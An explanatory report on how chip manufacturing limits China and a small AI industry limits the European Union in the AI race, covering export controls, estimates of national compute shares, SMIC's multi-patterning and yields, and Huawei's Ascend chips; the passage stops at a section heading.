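# How chip manufacturing limits China, and a small AI industry limits the European Union, in the AI race

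## Why chips and data centres matter in the AI race

The AI race is the contest between states and companies to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, places the United States and China far ahead of every other country. Companies compete for customers, and governments have joined in because they expect advanced AI to matter in war and in the economy. China's government wants the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. American officials cited that aim when they announced their first broad limits on chip sales to China in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

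A government has few ways to slow a rival's AI. Algorithms spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, and anyone can copy a dataset. Compute, the computing power available to train and run AI systems, is easier to restrict because it comes from physical machines that only a handful of companies can make. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the American restrictions on chips have always been aimed mainly at the AI that the chips make possible.

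### What developers use compute for

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model in batches and adjusts the numbers after each one. With more compute, a developer can train a larger model, feed it more data or train it for longer on problems with checkable answers. CSIS estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 chips, and cites expert estimates that a training run could need millions by 2030.

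Growth in training compute is not perfectly steady. GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, though its total was probably still higher once experiments are included. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of that went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on trials of new ideas at various scales, synthetic data generation and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public. Final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

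More compute for experiments lets researchers test more ideas and learn sooner which ones work at larger scale. The same figures suggest that followers have an advantage, since a company that can see which ideas worked elsewhere may avoid many of the failures. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu think three companies, with wide error margins, are too few to settle the question.

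Serving users, or inference, takes compute for every answer, and far more when a model reasons at length or works for hours on a task. A developer short of chips has to limit customers' usage or give them a weaker model, and either way it loses revenue that could have paid for more chips. It can shift some of the computing to users by releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. OpenAI runs its main models on rented servers and has around a billion users. Its compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). So even a frontier company, one whose models are at or near the highest capability reached so far, has to divide its compute between serving current customers and developing its next model. OpenAI has responded by expanding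 its compute, which rose from an estimated 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.7 million two years later.

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit that compares a chip's rated arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's 2022 H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on specifications, but slow memory or immature software can keep a chip well below its rated speed, so comparisons that include Chinese chips need particular care.

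### How an AI chip comes to exist

An AI chip here means a single packaged processor built for AI work, which may hold several pieces of silicon. Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is multiplying grids of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU) can do a great many of these multiplications at the same time, which is how hardware for video games became the standard equipment for AI (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. Google designs its own line, the TPU, largely for its own data centres, and AMD and Amazon have smaller ranges. The main Chinese designer is the telecoms company Huawei, with its Ascend series.

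Nvidia and Google send their chip designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. The foundry builds up circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, using light to project the pattern for each layer. It then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The logic die is the one that does the computing. Finer patterns fit more transistors in the same area. Each generation of chipmaking, or process node, has a name such as "7 nm", and newer nodes have smaller numbers. The leading AI chips of 2025 used nodes between 5 and 3 nm. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of the world's fabrication at advanced nodes. Across all nodes, Counterpoint Research put TSMC's share of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 75%, Samsung's at 6%, and that of SMIC, China's largest foundry, at 5%.

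TSMC depends in turn on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the patterns on chips. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print very fine patterns in one pass, and ASML is the only company that makes them, according to OSW's *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023). Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Two of ASML's DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i, can resolve features of about 38 nm, which is too coarse for a modern chip. Foundries get finer features from them by multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several passes. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* reports that this lets the machines serve 7 nm-class processes or finer. The extra passes take machine time, and each one adds a risk of error.

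Every chip factory makes some defective chips, so foundries track their yield, the share of dies or packages that work. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and Nvidia's are often about as large as current machines can print. Nvidia partly compensates by including spare cores. The full design of the die behind the H100 has 18,432 standard processing cores, but the products on sale use at most 16,896, so Nvidia can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip.

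A fast processor also needs to receive data quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. It has become more important because memory has improved more slowly than the speed at which processors do arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two thirds of what the leading American chip designers spent on components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

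Only three companies supply HBM in quantity. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, is not in that ranking. But its share of the much larger market for DRAM, the type of memory die that goes into HBM stacks, rose from 4% to 10% in a year.

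TSMC's packaging method joins logic dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by setting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries dense wiring between them. Packaging capacity limited world production of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then added capacity and memory became the scarce part, which Epoch AI expects it to remain through 2027. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. A chip designer who needs more logic dies can outbid a phone maker for them. HBM has no comparable pool of other customers to outbid, so output can grow only as fast as the memory makers build new lines.

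The finished chips go into servers, which are housed in data centres. A data centre draws roughly twice as much electricity as the chips inside it. The largest data centre owners, called hyperscalers, are chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that these five own over 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from hyperscalers and other cloud companies. A country can therefore compete in AI without making any chips, as long as someone there will pay for the chips, the buildings and the electricity.

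### The export controls of 2019 to 2024

Export controls are rules that require a licence to sell certain goods abroad, in this case chips, memory, chipmaking machines or AI models. The first one that mattered in the AI race was Dutch. In 2018 the Netherlands licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, American officials wanted to stop the sale but could not block it directly, because their rules covered a foreign-made machine only if American parts made up more than 25% of its value, and ASML's fell short. They lobbied the Dutch government instead, and gave the prime minister an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019 and the Dutch government did not renew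 it. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China.

The American rules of 7 October 2022 went much further. They required licences for advanced AI chips, for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and for equipment going to Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below or comparably advanced memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally refuse licences for equipment going to such factories if a Chinese company owned them. A chip needed a licence if it both had links to other chips carrying at least 600 gigabytes per second and had a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800, more than three times the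 threshold.

Since the restrictions applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could slow the links, leave the AI arithmetic unchanged, and keep selling to China under the names A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced a rule to close this gap on 17 October 2023. The rule replaced the link test with one for performance density (processing performance divided by die area) to prevent another workaround. It also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and listed warning signs that a foundry's customer might be ordering restricted chips for a Chinese designer such as Huawei, which could not simply send its best designs to TSMC.

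Controls on memory followed on 2 December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) set out restrictions on HBM, including much of the HBM made outside the United States. The bureau's reason was that large-scale training and inference both depend on it. The package also covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 entities, including chip factories and toolmakers, to the US trade blacklist. It removed the 2019 obstacle for a range of foreign-made machines, because a single American-made chip inside one could now bring it under American jurisdiction. The Dutch government had already tightened its own policy on DUV. At the start of 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the government had partly withdrawn a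 licence to ship two of the company's newer DUV models to China.

By the end of 2024, US export controls covered nearly every way China could get advanced compute, from finished chips to the machines used to make them, although Washington has since allowed some chip sales to resume. China has capable AI developers and a state willing to spend heavily, but it is held back mainly by which chips it can make and which it is allowed to buy.

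The European Union is limited mainly by its small AI industry rather than by access to chips. These controls target China and other countries under an American arms embargo, so European companies can order Nvidia's best chips, but few have the money and somewhere to run them. The EU has few large data centres, little capital for AI and only one developer of large general models, Mistral of Paris. Its governments plan to help pay for "AI gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each, but these still need investors, electricity and paying customers.

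## How much AI computing power each side has

The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI compute. China has between 5% and 10%, and the European Union probably has less than 5%. No government or company publishes a full count, so researchers estimate these shares from company accounts, customs records and lists of data centres. Their estimates differ, mostly because they count different things.

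### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI bases its ownership data on chip sales. Nvidia publishes its revenue but not how many chips each customer bought, so Epoch AI uses revenue and estimated prices to estimate how many chips Nvidia sold. It then divides them among buyers using Nvidia's remarks to investors, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. For China, it counts sales of the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market (the A800, H800 and H20) and assumes Chinese customers bought every Ascend chip Huawei made.

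By this method, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's H100-equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. Google had about 25%, or some 5 million H100e. The five American hyperscalers together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The full American share must be higher, because Epoch AI's 71% leaves out smaller American owners such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. Epoch AI includes European owners in a large "other" group that it has not broken down.

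The 5% for China is probably too low. It excludes smuggled chips, foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent time, and chips from every Chinese designer except Huawei. Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, one of the omitted designers, to its sales data.

### Where the chips are

American companies own many data centres abroad, so a count by location can differ from a count by owner. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a second dataset, on chip imports, that tracks where chips end up. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records can show where most of them go next. Epoch AI adds an estimate of the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, on this count, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Washington think tank IFP puts the United States' share at roughly 75%.

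Reporting on the import data from Taipei, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, estimated that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power. The average chip in China therefore has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere.

The headline import figures set only an upper limit on the EU's share, because the 18% left after the American and Chinese shares also includes Britain, Japan, the Gulf states and every other country. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, directly estimates the share for Europe as a whole at roughly 5%. The project keeps a database of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. Its definition of Europe includes Britain and Norway, which are outside the EU. It finds that most European AI compute is currently in the Nordic countries, so excluding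 Norway could lower the figure substantially.

Europe's share may be less than 5%. Europe 2031 expects European sites to reach around 2 GW by the end of 2026. It puts the world total at about 30 GW at the start of that year, growing about 2.2-fold annually, which would make 66 GW by the end. Europe would then have only 3%. The true share could be higher, because the database may miss some sites, including ordinary data centres that house a few AI chips. A range of 3% to 5% seems fair for Europe, and somewhat less for the EU alone.

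Data centres in Europe may be owned or used by companies from elsewhere. An American hyperscaler may own the building and rent the chips to an American or Chinese developer. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described reports that the Beijing company Moonshot was looking for remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe through neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Those chips would count as European by location but Chinese by use. Counting chips by use comes closest to measuring what a country's developers can train and run, but no public dataset measures regional shares this way.

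### Why China's share doubles when measured in watts

Some forecasters measure compute by the electricity it needs, in gigawatts. Europe 2031 does so because governments plan power grids in gigawatts, and because Europe and the United States use the same chips and so can be compared fairly this way. Gigawatts compare China with either of them much less fairly. Using Epoch AI's ownership data, Europe 2031 calculates China's share of compute as about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts.

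Chinese-owned chips deliver roughly 40% of the compute per watt of chips elsewhere, so China needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same rated compute. China gets 5% of the world's AI compute from 11.5% of the power, or 0.43 times the world average compute per watt. The rest of the world gets 95% of the compute from 88.5% of the power, or 1.07 times the average, and 0.43 ÷ 1.07 is about 0.4.

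Chinese manufacturing is only part of the reason that AI chips in China have a low average speed per watt. Nvidia's H20 chips in China also lower the average. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the American limits on chip speed, and it has about 15% of the H100's rated speed but draws more than half as much power.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
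| Epoch AI, chip owners | Chips owned at the end of 2025, in H100e | More than 71% | Just over 5% | Not separated |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Compute acquired since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% | Part of the remaining 18% |
| Europe 2031 | Power capacity in 2026, in gigawatts | – | 11.5% | About 5%, with Britain and Norway |

Gigawatt figures are also hard to compare because some cover only the chips and others the whole data centre. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW, while Europe 2031 gives 30 GW for the same month. The figures differ partly because Epoch AI counts only the chips' maximum draw, which is about half of what their data centres need. Epoch AI's later ownership data also imply a larger world total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, since Google's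 5 million were a quarter of it. At the same power per H100e, 20 million would need about 13 GW for the chips alone and 27 GW for the whole data centres, which is close to Europe 2031's 30 GW.

### Do smuggled chips explain the gap between 5% and 10%?

Epoch AI's ownership data don't count smuggled chips as China's, so one way to try to reconcile its two figures for China is to add them. If the world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, China's recorded share was a little over 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million more, with a median of 660,000. Adding these doesn't change the world total, because Nvidia sold the chips and the data already count them under another owner.

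Under the median estimate, China has about 1.7 million H100e, or 8.5% of the total. Its share is about 7% under the low estimate and about 13% under the high one. Smuggling could therefore account for most of the gap, or even exceed it.

Other explanations are possible. The import data include chips that China makes itself, which may add designers missing from the ownership data, and they extend into 2026. It is also unclear how many smuggled chips the import data include. Some are probably included, since Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers that pattern consistent with smuggling.

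More recent evidence suggests a larger flow. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At Epoch AI's January ratio of power to compute, that is at least 2.2 million H100e if the figure covers only the chips' power, or 1.1 million if it covers the power of whole data centres. Some of these chips may have arrived in 2026, when the world total was also much larger, so the figure cannot simply be included in the calculation for 2025.

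The better estimate of the compute inside China is about 10%. The 5% figure is better read as what Chinese companies bought through recorded sales of the main brands. Neither figure includes the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad. The smuggling estimate also excludes it because Epoch AI counted only chips that physically entered the country.

### How fast the total is growing

Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, the 20 million H100e of late 2025 would have become 40 million by the end of July 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres, only three of them in China, had about 12 million H100e in July, or roughly 27% of all deployed compute. This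 implies a similar world total of about 44 million, though the 12 million seems to include sites still under construction.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in total computing power will also approach 2.5-fold a year.

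If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of it is always less than a year old. To hold its share, a country has to buy 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, and one that buys the same number of equally fast chips quickly loses share. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than all the compute in China at the end of 2025, including the median estimate for smuggled chips.

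The American lead has widened since early 2025. 何 reported that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% over the period since 2022. China's share by ownership has been falling, and official Nvidia exports to China paused in 2025 after Washington tightened its controls on the H20 chip. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of compute, at least by rated speed. Europe's share fell from 6–7% in early 2025 to about 5%, according to Europe 2031.

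The apparent drop in China's share of AI computing power from 15% to 5% is mostly due to a change of method. The older figure, which is still widely quoted, dates from May 2025, when Epoch AI put China at 15% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and the United States at about three quarters. Epoch AI based these shares on a list of known clusters rather than on chip sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that introduced the list, estimated that the list covered only 10–20% of the world total and acknowledged that owners report their machines unevenly. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data for their own comparison and treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because China discloses so little.

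### What rated speed leaves out

H100-equivalents don't account for memory speed, memory capacity, software, or how well chips communicate with each other. They also don't account for idle time, and chips may sit unused for weeks or months after delivery.

Memory speed matters most when a model is answering users. The model produces its answer one small piece of text at a time, and the chip has to read a large part of the model's parameters from memory for each piece. The processor is often idle for much of that time. An H20 counts as only about 0.15 of an H100 by rated speed, but its memory is slightly faster, so the H100e figure considerably understates the value of China's H20s for serving users.

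The newest American systems also rate higher when memory and communication between chips are counted. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that includes both. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. American companies buy most of the new hardware behind that growth.

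## Printing advanced processors without the best machines

SMIC makes China's most advanced processors on DUV machines from ASML. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, China's 7 nm chips depended on machines that it had stockpiled before the export restrictions took effect. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to put each wafer through many extra steps, which limits how many working chips it can make. Even with those steps, its transistors are only about half as dense as those in Nvidia's newest chips, which limits what each chip can do.

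### How SMIC prints lines finer than its machines can resolve

A DUV machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The factory then washes away part of the coating and etches the pattern into the material underneath. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. DUV machines for advanced chips use 193 nm light, and EUV machines use 13.5 nm light. "Immersion" DUV machines sharpen the image with a thin layer of water over the wafer. At their limit, lines and the gaps between them are each about 38 nm wide, so the distance from one line to the next, called the pitch, is about 76 nm.

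SMIC needs less than half that. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030. They measured wires at a pitch of 32.5 nm on N+3, the newest of SMIC's 7 nm-class processes. The usual way to get below the limit of a single exposure is self-aligned double patterning:

1. The machine prints lines at twice the final pitch, and the factory etches them into a row of temporary ridges.
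2. The factory coats the wafer with a thin film, which also covers the sides of every ridge.
3. It etches the film off the flat surfaces and then removes the ridges. Two thin walls remain for each ridge, so the pitch has halved.
4. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer beneath.
5. It makes further exposures to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a break.

Double patterning can reach a pitch of about 40 nm. For anything finer, the factory repeats steps 2 and 3 with the walls as the new ridges, which is called quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC uses it to make fins, the thin strips of silicon that carry a transistor's current. SMIC seems to print lines 128 nm apart to end up with fins 32 nm apart. The lowest layer of wires also appears to need quadruple patterning, while the next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, need only double patterning. TSMC's N6 process has a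 similar density, but its tightest wires are about 40 nm apart, so they don't need quadruple patterning.

Every extra round adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, and usually more masks. Each step takes time and adds another chance that a stray particle or an uneven etch will ruin a die. Errors also build on each other. If the film in step 2 is too thick, the walls come out too wide and the gaps between them too narrow. The masks that cut the lines also have to line up with a pattern already on the wafer. ASML's best immersion machines can align two patterns to within 2.5 nm, which is more than a tenth of the width of the narrowest wires on N+3. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* notes that these placement errors become more serious as patterning gets more aggressive.

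EUV avoids these passes, but its machines are more expensive. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) gives a price of nearly $90 million for an immersion DUV machine and more than $200 million for ASML's most advanced EUV systems.

### Why SMIC's transistors are half as dense

SMIC's N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N6, which uses EUV for several layers, fits about 108 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*. SMIC made up for its coarser machines partly through layout. For example, it puts electrical contacts directly on top of the working part of the transistor, while N6 puts them to one side. These densities are for a standard mix of two common circuits, so a whole chip will average less.

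Matching N6 still leaves SMIC far behind, because N6 refines a process that TSMC put into production in 2018. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P, which fits about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice as many as N+3. A denser process fits more arithmetic units on the same die and normally uses less energy per operation. The fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts. Apple's efficiency core does 20% more integer work on about 1 watt, though Ahmad and Wagner attribute some of that difference to Huawei's older core designs.

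Epoch AI expects the twofold gap in density to last through 2030, because SMIC has few easy improvements left. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020. To get there, SMIC would probably have to move at least one more wiring layer to quadruple patterning. They think each change needed for N+4 is plausible alone, but that the combination would make it harder to develop than N+3 was. The following process, N+5, might reach 164 million if SMIC learned to run power wiring along the back of the wafer.

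TSMC plans to start making 1.6 nm-class chips by 2028 and 1.4 nm-class chips by 2029. Epoch AI's figures imply that the 1.6 nm process will fit at least 250 million transistors per square millimetre, about 1.8 times the density of N+4. Huawei hopes to get around the density limit by stacking logic dies, but it doesn't plan to do so in its Ascend AI chips until 2030.

### Why large dies fail more often

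SMIC could partly make up for low density with larger dies, but its yield would drop. If defects fall at random and a single one ruins a die, the yield Y is

Y = exp(−D × A)

where D is the average number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. D × A is then the average number of defects per die, and the exponential gives the probability of having none.

In one example, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies work for the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. Solving 0.70 = exp(−D × 137) gives a defect density, D, of about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre, or one defect in every 384 mm². At that density, an 800 mm² die, close to the largest that current machines can print, would have a yield of exp(−0.0026 × 800), or about 12%.

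At the same defect density, doubling a die's area squares its yield. About 35% of 400 mm² dies work, so only about 12% of 800 mm² dies do (35% of 35%). A designer who wants 800 mm² of working silicon therefore needs much less wafer with two 400 mm² dies. The factory can test them first and package only the good ones, so each finished pair uses about 2,300 mm² of wafer, compared with about 6,400 mm² for each working 800 mm² die.

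Huawei switched to smaller dies in its latest AI chip, the Ascend 950 of 2026, which has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each. The Ascend 910C of 2025 had two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the 950. At the defect density in the example, only 18% of 665 mm² dies would work, so SMIC would use more than three times as much wafer area for each 910C as for each 950.

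The 70% is an assumption, and SMIC's true yields could be higher or lower. The formula also underestimates the yield of a chip with spare cores. Smaller dies still have an advantage on a process with many defects.

### What the finished chips can do

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has slower memory and handles the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's request. The 950DT has faster memory, so it is the better comparison with Nvidia's main chips.

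| | Ascend 950DT (2026) | Nvidia H100 (2022) | Nvidia B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,000 trillion | 1,979 trillion | – |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | No native support | 13,500 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Price | About $20,000 (assumed) | – | About $40,000 |

The 950DT is about half as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as a chip that Nvidia began shipping four years earlier. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic. Per dollar, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic, and the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth. The per-dollar comparisons depend on a price that Epoch AI assumed for the 950DT, since there is no authoritative figure. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's better software to widen the gap in practice.

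Transistor density explains only part of the difference. TSMC makes the H100 and B300 on versions of its 5 nm process, so their density is about 1.2 times that of N+3. The B300 also has about twice as much logic silicon as the Ascend 950. Together, density and area account for a factor of about 2.4 in the 6.75-fold difference. The remaining factor of nearly three comes from things such as clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units. The older process probably affects some of these too, because a chip that uses more energy per operation has to run slower to avoid overheating. Huawei also used some of the die to make the 950 easier to program.

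The full twofold gap in density applies to Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei had originally scheduled the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of that year, but it has since brought the 960DT forward to the first quarter, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, so a 960DT that arrives on time would roughly halve Nvidia's lead in arithmetic.

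Process improvements can't account for most of this growth. The 960 uses the same N+3 process as the 950. The 970, due in late 2028, will probably use N+4, which would increase density by about 20%. To reach four times the 950's performance, Huawei will need larger dies or more of them in each package. Larger dies bring back the yield problem, and adding parts to a package creates more points of failure. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

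### How many wafers SMIC can process

SMIC does not publish its advanced capacity, and estimates are hard to compare. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company wants to raise its 7 nm and 5 nm output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. For everything at 22 nm and below, the same article gives 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. It also mentions a goal of 500,000 a month by 2030, about 25 times the starting point.

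At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would need roughly six weeks to make the dies for the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that Huawei reportedly aims to produce in 2026. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm². At a yield of 35%, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s, so Huawei's target would take about 30,000 wafers. Packaging losses or a lower yield would raise that number, but even 60,000 wafers would be only three months of output.

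AI chips share these production lines with other products, though. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and ten million phone chips of 137 mm² would also take about 30,000 wafers at a 70% yield. Other chip designers want wafers too. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than its ability to design chips. Epoch AI considers memory an even tighter limit on Huawei in 2026. The wafer calculation is consistent with both views, since SMIC could probably print enough dies for Huawei's AI chips but not for everyone who wants to use its advanced processes.

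Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would have 160,000 unfinished wafers in production, while TSMC would have 60,000. The delay also slows improvements to the process, because engineers wait longer to see whether a change has raised the yield.

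SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state newspaper *Global Times*. SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said the industry expected a severe capacity crunch in 2027 that would last until at least the middle of 2028. The utilization and revenue figures cover all of SMIC's processes, and Zhao attributed the strong quarter partly to power, memory and controller chips for AI systems, so the results are weak evidence about yields on N+3.

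Huawei is adding two dedicated plants, whose ownership is unclear, and they could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong. Ahmad and Wagner say the government directed it to do so. Once Hua Hong can use the processes, sanctions on SMIC alone will have less effect.

### Which machines China can still buy

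New factories need more lithography machines. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Dutch rules still allow some Chinese factories to buy ASML's NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, but SMIC's advanced lines cannot get new ones, so they need Chinese-made machines to expand much further. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and 14% in the second quarter of 2026.

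Members of both chambers of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close China's remaining route to advanced chips. The act would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It would also ban servicing the machines these companies already own, and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. The act was still a bill in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The servicing ban could hurt more than the sales ban, because every advanced chip China makes depends on ASML machines that need regular maintenance. Chinese factories have begun to prepare by using independent engineers and grey-market parts.

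In 2025 Washington also imposed broad limits on sales of chip-design software to China by companies such as Synopsys and Cadence, then lifted them within two months as part of a trade deal linked to rare earths. Huawei still can't buy the software because it remains on the US trade blacklist, and it has designed its recent chips with Chinese tools.

Since the end of 2025, China has responded by requiring factories that add capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Chinese companies supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share was above 40% for the machines that etch wafers and deposit thin films, but only 18% for lithography machines, which were mostly for older processes and packaging.

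### China's own DUV machines

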